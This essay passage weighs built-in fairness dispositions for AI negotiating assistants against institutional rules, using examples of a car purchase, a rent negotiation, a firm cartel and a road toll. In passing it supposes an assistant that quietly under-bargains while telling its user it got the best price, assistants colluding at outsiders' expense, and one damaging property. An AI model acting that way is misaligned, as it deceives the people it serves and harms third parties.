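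*Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports a second experiment, in which participants played two games for real stakes. In one, they contributed to a common fund. In the other, the result depended on whoever made the least effort. Participants could not use AI themselves, but when they knew that others in their group might consult it, they contributed less to the fund and made less effort in the other game.

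Participants' willingness to match others did not seem to change, since the share who cooperate if others do stayed about the same. But they expected others to contribute less, thought a smaller contribution was appropriate, and felt more distant from group members who might be using AI. This fits the argument that cooperation depends on beliefs about other players. If the same holds for agents that act on people's behalf, an agent's fair disposition would encourage cooperation only if the people on the other side knew about it and believed in it.

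### The case for building fairness in

The argument for a built-in disposition starts from the claim that loyal assistants will sometimes leave all their users worse off, and that an aversion to unequal outcomes would prevent some of these failures. The experiments with learning agents give this some support. But the argument also needs several premises that those experiments could not test, because their agents had no users. Developers must be entitled to install the disposition, and users must be able to accept it knowingly. The disposition must also compare outcomes among the right people, survive market competition, and not harm anyone outside the deal.

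#### Loyalty

Suppose Rita would pay up to $10,000 for a used car and the seller would accept anything above $8,000. A skilled assistant could get it for $8,200, leaving Rita $1,800 better off and the seller $200. As in the dictator game, an assistant with a β above 0.5 would split the gain evenly, raising the price to $9,000 and giving away $800 of Rita's money. With a lower β, such as the human average, it would keep the price at $8,200.

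Rita has good reason to object to the first assistant. She hired it to act for her, and the $800 adds nothing to the total the two sides share, which is $2,000 at either price. If she wanted to be generous, she could have told the assistant to offer more.

A social dilemma is different, because cooperation increases the amount to be shared. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two assistants that cooperate earn their users 3 each instead of 1. If Rita could choose one disposition for every assistant, including her own, she would choose one that cooperates. A developer can therefore argue that the disposition serves her interests over many encounters, even though it sometimes passes up a gain. That argument is much weaker for haggling, because someone who buys as often as they sell would only break even, and someone who usually has the stronger bargaining position would lose.

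An assistant could avoid the conflict by adopting its user's social preferences. Some people would gladly pay $9,000 if they knew the seller would otherwise gain almost nothing. OpenAI's default assumption that users have a weak preference for kindness is a small step in this direction. However, an assistant that copied a selfish user would be selfish, so this approach would not solve the dilemmas that selfish users create. The assistant would also need to know how generous its user was, and people's measured preferences vary considerably from task to task.

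#### Consent and disclosure

The simplest reply to the loyalty objection is that users can agree to the disposition, but they can do so only if they know about it. A hidden disposition would also conflict with existing rules, since Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to make clear when it is not fully helping, instead of quietly doing a worse job. An assistant would break that rule if it bargained less hard than it could and told Rita it had got the best price.

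A developer could disclose the fairness disposition and let users switch it off. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. Making fairness a default would respect the user's choice, but the decision to keep it on or switch it off would become a social dilemma.

Suppose half of all users leave fairness on. Their assistants cooperate with everyone, while assistants with fairness off always defect. In the same prisoner's dilemma, users with fairness on earn an average of 1.5 and users with it off earn 3. Everyone has a reason to switch it off, but if they all do, they earn 1 each. Now suppose assistants can see one another's settings, and those with fairness on cooperate only with others that have it on. Users with it on then earn an average of 2, and those with it off earn 1. So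 for cooperation to last, it matters more that other assistants can see the setting than that the user knows about it.

Such disclosure has to be hard to fake, which may be easier for software to achieve than for people. According to the 2024 analysis, assistants could make commitments that others can verify, for example by letting programs inspect one another before they act. But disclosure can also hurt the user. A seller who learned that Rita's assistant minded being ahead but not being behind could safely demand nearly $10,000 for the car.

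#### Whose inequality counts

In the experiments, agents compared their own rewards. Assistants have to compare their users' gains instead, which neither assistant can observe directly. The assistants' own rewards would not show whether one user gained more than the other. A developer might give each assistant a reward of 1 for completing any purchase, so the buyer's and seller's assistants would receive equal rewards whether the car sold for $8,001 or $9,999.

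To calculate the fair price of $9,000, Rita's assistant needs to know the lowest price the seller would accept. The seller has a reason to overstate that price. If the seller claims to need $9,000, an even split of the remaining $1,000 sets the price at $9,500. People may also want to keep this information private, as Rita did with her taste in restaurants.

A designer must also choose between comparing what people gain from the deal and comparing how well off they are overall. Suppose a landlord with an income of $200,000 and a tenant with an income of $20,000 are negotiating a rent, and both would accept anything between $900 and $1,100 a month. If the assistants compare gains, the fair rent is $1,000. If they compare incomes, the landlord is far ahead at any rent in that range, so a landlord's assistant with a β above 0.5 would offer $900. The tenant would still be behind, and a tenant's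 assistant with a high enough α might damage the landlord's property to narrow the gap if it could. Equality of income therefore seems a poor aim for a single negotiation, even to someone who thinks incomes are too unequal. The earlier problem of whether to compare money, need or desert also arises here.

#### Customers who leave

If fairness costs users money, they may move to an assistant without it. In the model by Fernandes and colleagues, people adopted selfish systems over kinder ones for this reason. OpenAI gives developers who build on its models broad freedom partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. A developer whose assistant gave away $800 on a car would face the same pressure.

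Real customers consider more than results when choosing an agent. In Mayer and colleagues' experiment, participants mostly rejected the agent that got the most points for itself, even though its teams did as well as the best teams, or nearly as well. But that agent got ahead of the person choosing it, whereas a hard-bargaining assistant gets its user ahead of someone else. The finding that people mind being behind more than being ahead suggests that many would like such an assistant.

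Customers might stay because they never notice the cost. Rita knows she paid $9,000 but doesn't know she could have paid $8,200. But a developer that relied on this would have to stop disclosing the disposition, and disclosure was what made it acceptable. Review sites could also reveal the cost by running the same purchase through several assistants and publishing the prices.

A developer acting alone is therefore in a difficult position. According to the 2024 analysis, where rules of conduct can solve a collective problem, either a regulator would have to impose them or the industry would have to agree on them, with penalties large enough that no provider gains by breaking them to benefit its users.

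#### Fairness that becomes collusion

Assistants that treat one another well may do so at the expense of others. Levine and Muthukrishna's project covers this risk. The Centre for Human Progress compares agents that bargain with one another to a cartel, whose members profit by overcharging customers.

The production game studied by Yao and colleagues, in which two firms that cooperate each cut their output from 5 units to 3.75, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the price falls as output rises because each additional buyer is willing to pay a little less. The buyers' total gain, meaning what they would have paid minus what they do pay, is then half the square of the total output:

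| | Each firm's profit | Buyers' total gain | Everyone's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms compete** | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| **Firms cooperate** | 28.1 | 28.1 | 84.4 |

The firms are equal in both rows, so an aversion to inequality between them does not count against either row. Together they gain about 6, and the buyers lose about 22.

Including the buyers in the comparison does not necessarily help, because the result depends on how the designer counts them. If the formula treats them as one party, cooperation between the firms looks perfectly fair, since all three parties gain 28.1. If it treats them as 100 separate people, each buyer gains only about 0.28, far less than either firm.

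Collusion need not involve prices. Hughes and co-authors suggest that if assistants make it easier to schedule meetings with other people who have assistants, users may come to favour one another over everyone else. In a more extreme case, the agents that helped their peers during the attack on Hugging Face harmed outsiders by cooperating. A disposition to be fair would have to cover everyone affected, but an assistant often knows little about people who are not taking part.

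### Leaving fairness to institutions

The rival view is that assistants should be loyal and honest, and that laws, contracts and market rules should deal with the consequences. This is how people usually treat human representatives. People don't expect a buyer's agent to look after the seller, but the law forbids fraud, and governments can use taxes to reduce inequality. A tax can account for a person's whole income, which an assistant negotiating a single lease cannot do well.

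This approach also avoids giving a few companies the power to decide what is fair. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same concern applies to inequality aversion. A developer that chose β for hundreds of millions of assistants would be setting a distribution policy that no voter had approved, whereas a legislature can make that choice in public and voters can replace the legislators.

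Rules can also succeed where inequality aversion fails. Suppose many drivers use assistants to choose between two roads. The back road always takes 60 minutes. The main road takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 if half do, and so on in proportion. Selfish assistants all choose the main road because it is never slower, so everyone drives for 60 minutes. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes.

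Inequality-averse assistants with a β below 1 would make the same mistake. A driver on the faster main road feels some guilt about being ahead, but never enough to accept the slower journey. When everyone is stuck on the main road, they are all equal, so the formula applies no penalty. If the city charges a main-road toll that drivers consider as bad as 30 minutes of delay, half of them switch to the back road, even if each assistant cares only about its own user. If the city then shares the revenue equally among all drivers, each is as well off as with a 45-minute journey and no toll.

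An assistant that cared about total travel time could also produce the even split, so this example does not count against every social preference. But the toll works even if some developers build selfish assistants. For the same reason, a law against price-fixing can protect buyers from assistants that are fair only to one another. Experiments also support using outside mechanisms like these, since the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated most under contracts and mediators.

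Institutions can act quickly if somebody has designed them to. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Many experts have blamed automated trading programs, which fed a cycle of selling. A circuit breaker, an automatic rule that pauses trading, stopped the cycle, and prices recovered most of their losses within about 20 minutes.

The main weakness of this approach is that rules have to describe the problem in advance. A law can require people to pay for goods in a shop, but it is much harder to write one about who should buy a ticket for the fireworks or how hard a friend's assistant may push for sushi. Hughes and co-authors doubt that anyone could list the right constraints for such cases, because the best behaviour depends on what others do and changes over time. A purely loyal assistant may also be very good at finding loopholes.

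Enforcement is another difficulty. The Centre for Human Progress summarises research showing that human societies sustain cooperation more easily when defection is visible and has consequences. Punishing defectors usually leaves the punisher worse off, so people may leave it to others. Few users would sue over $50 lost in an unfair deal, even if assistants made millions of such deals a day. Sanctions can also enforce bad norms as effectively as good ones, so Levine and Muthukrishna plan to judge the norms that agents adopt against separate standards of fairness.

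Institutions could also require assistants to have a cooperative disposition, rather than serve as a substitute for one. If a regulator made every assistant cooperate with others that do the same, no developer would lose customers by complying, and users would know what they were getting. The regulator would still have to define cooperation, decide whose interests count, and check that assistants behaved as required toward people other than their users.
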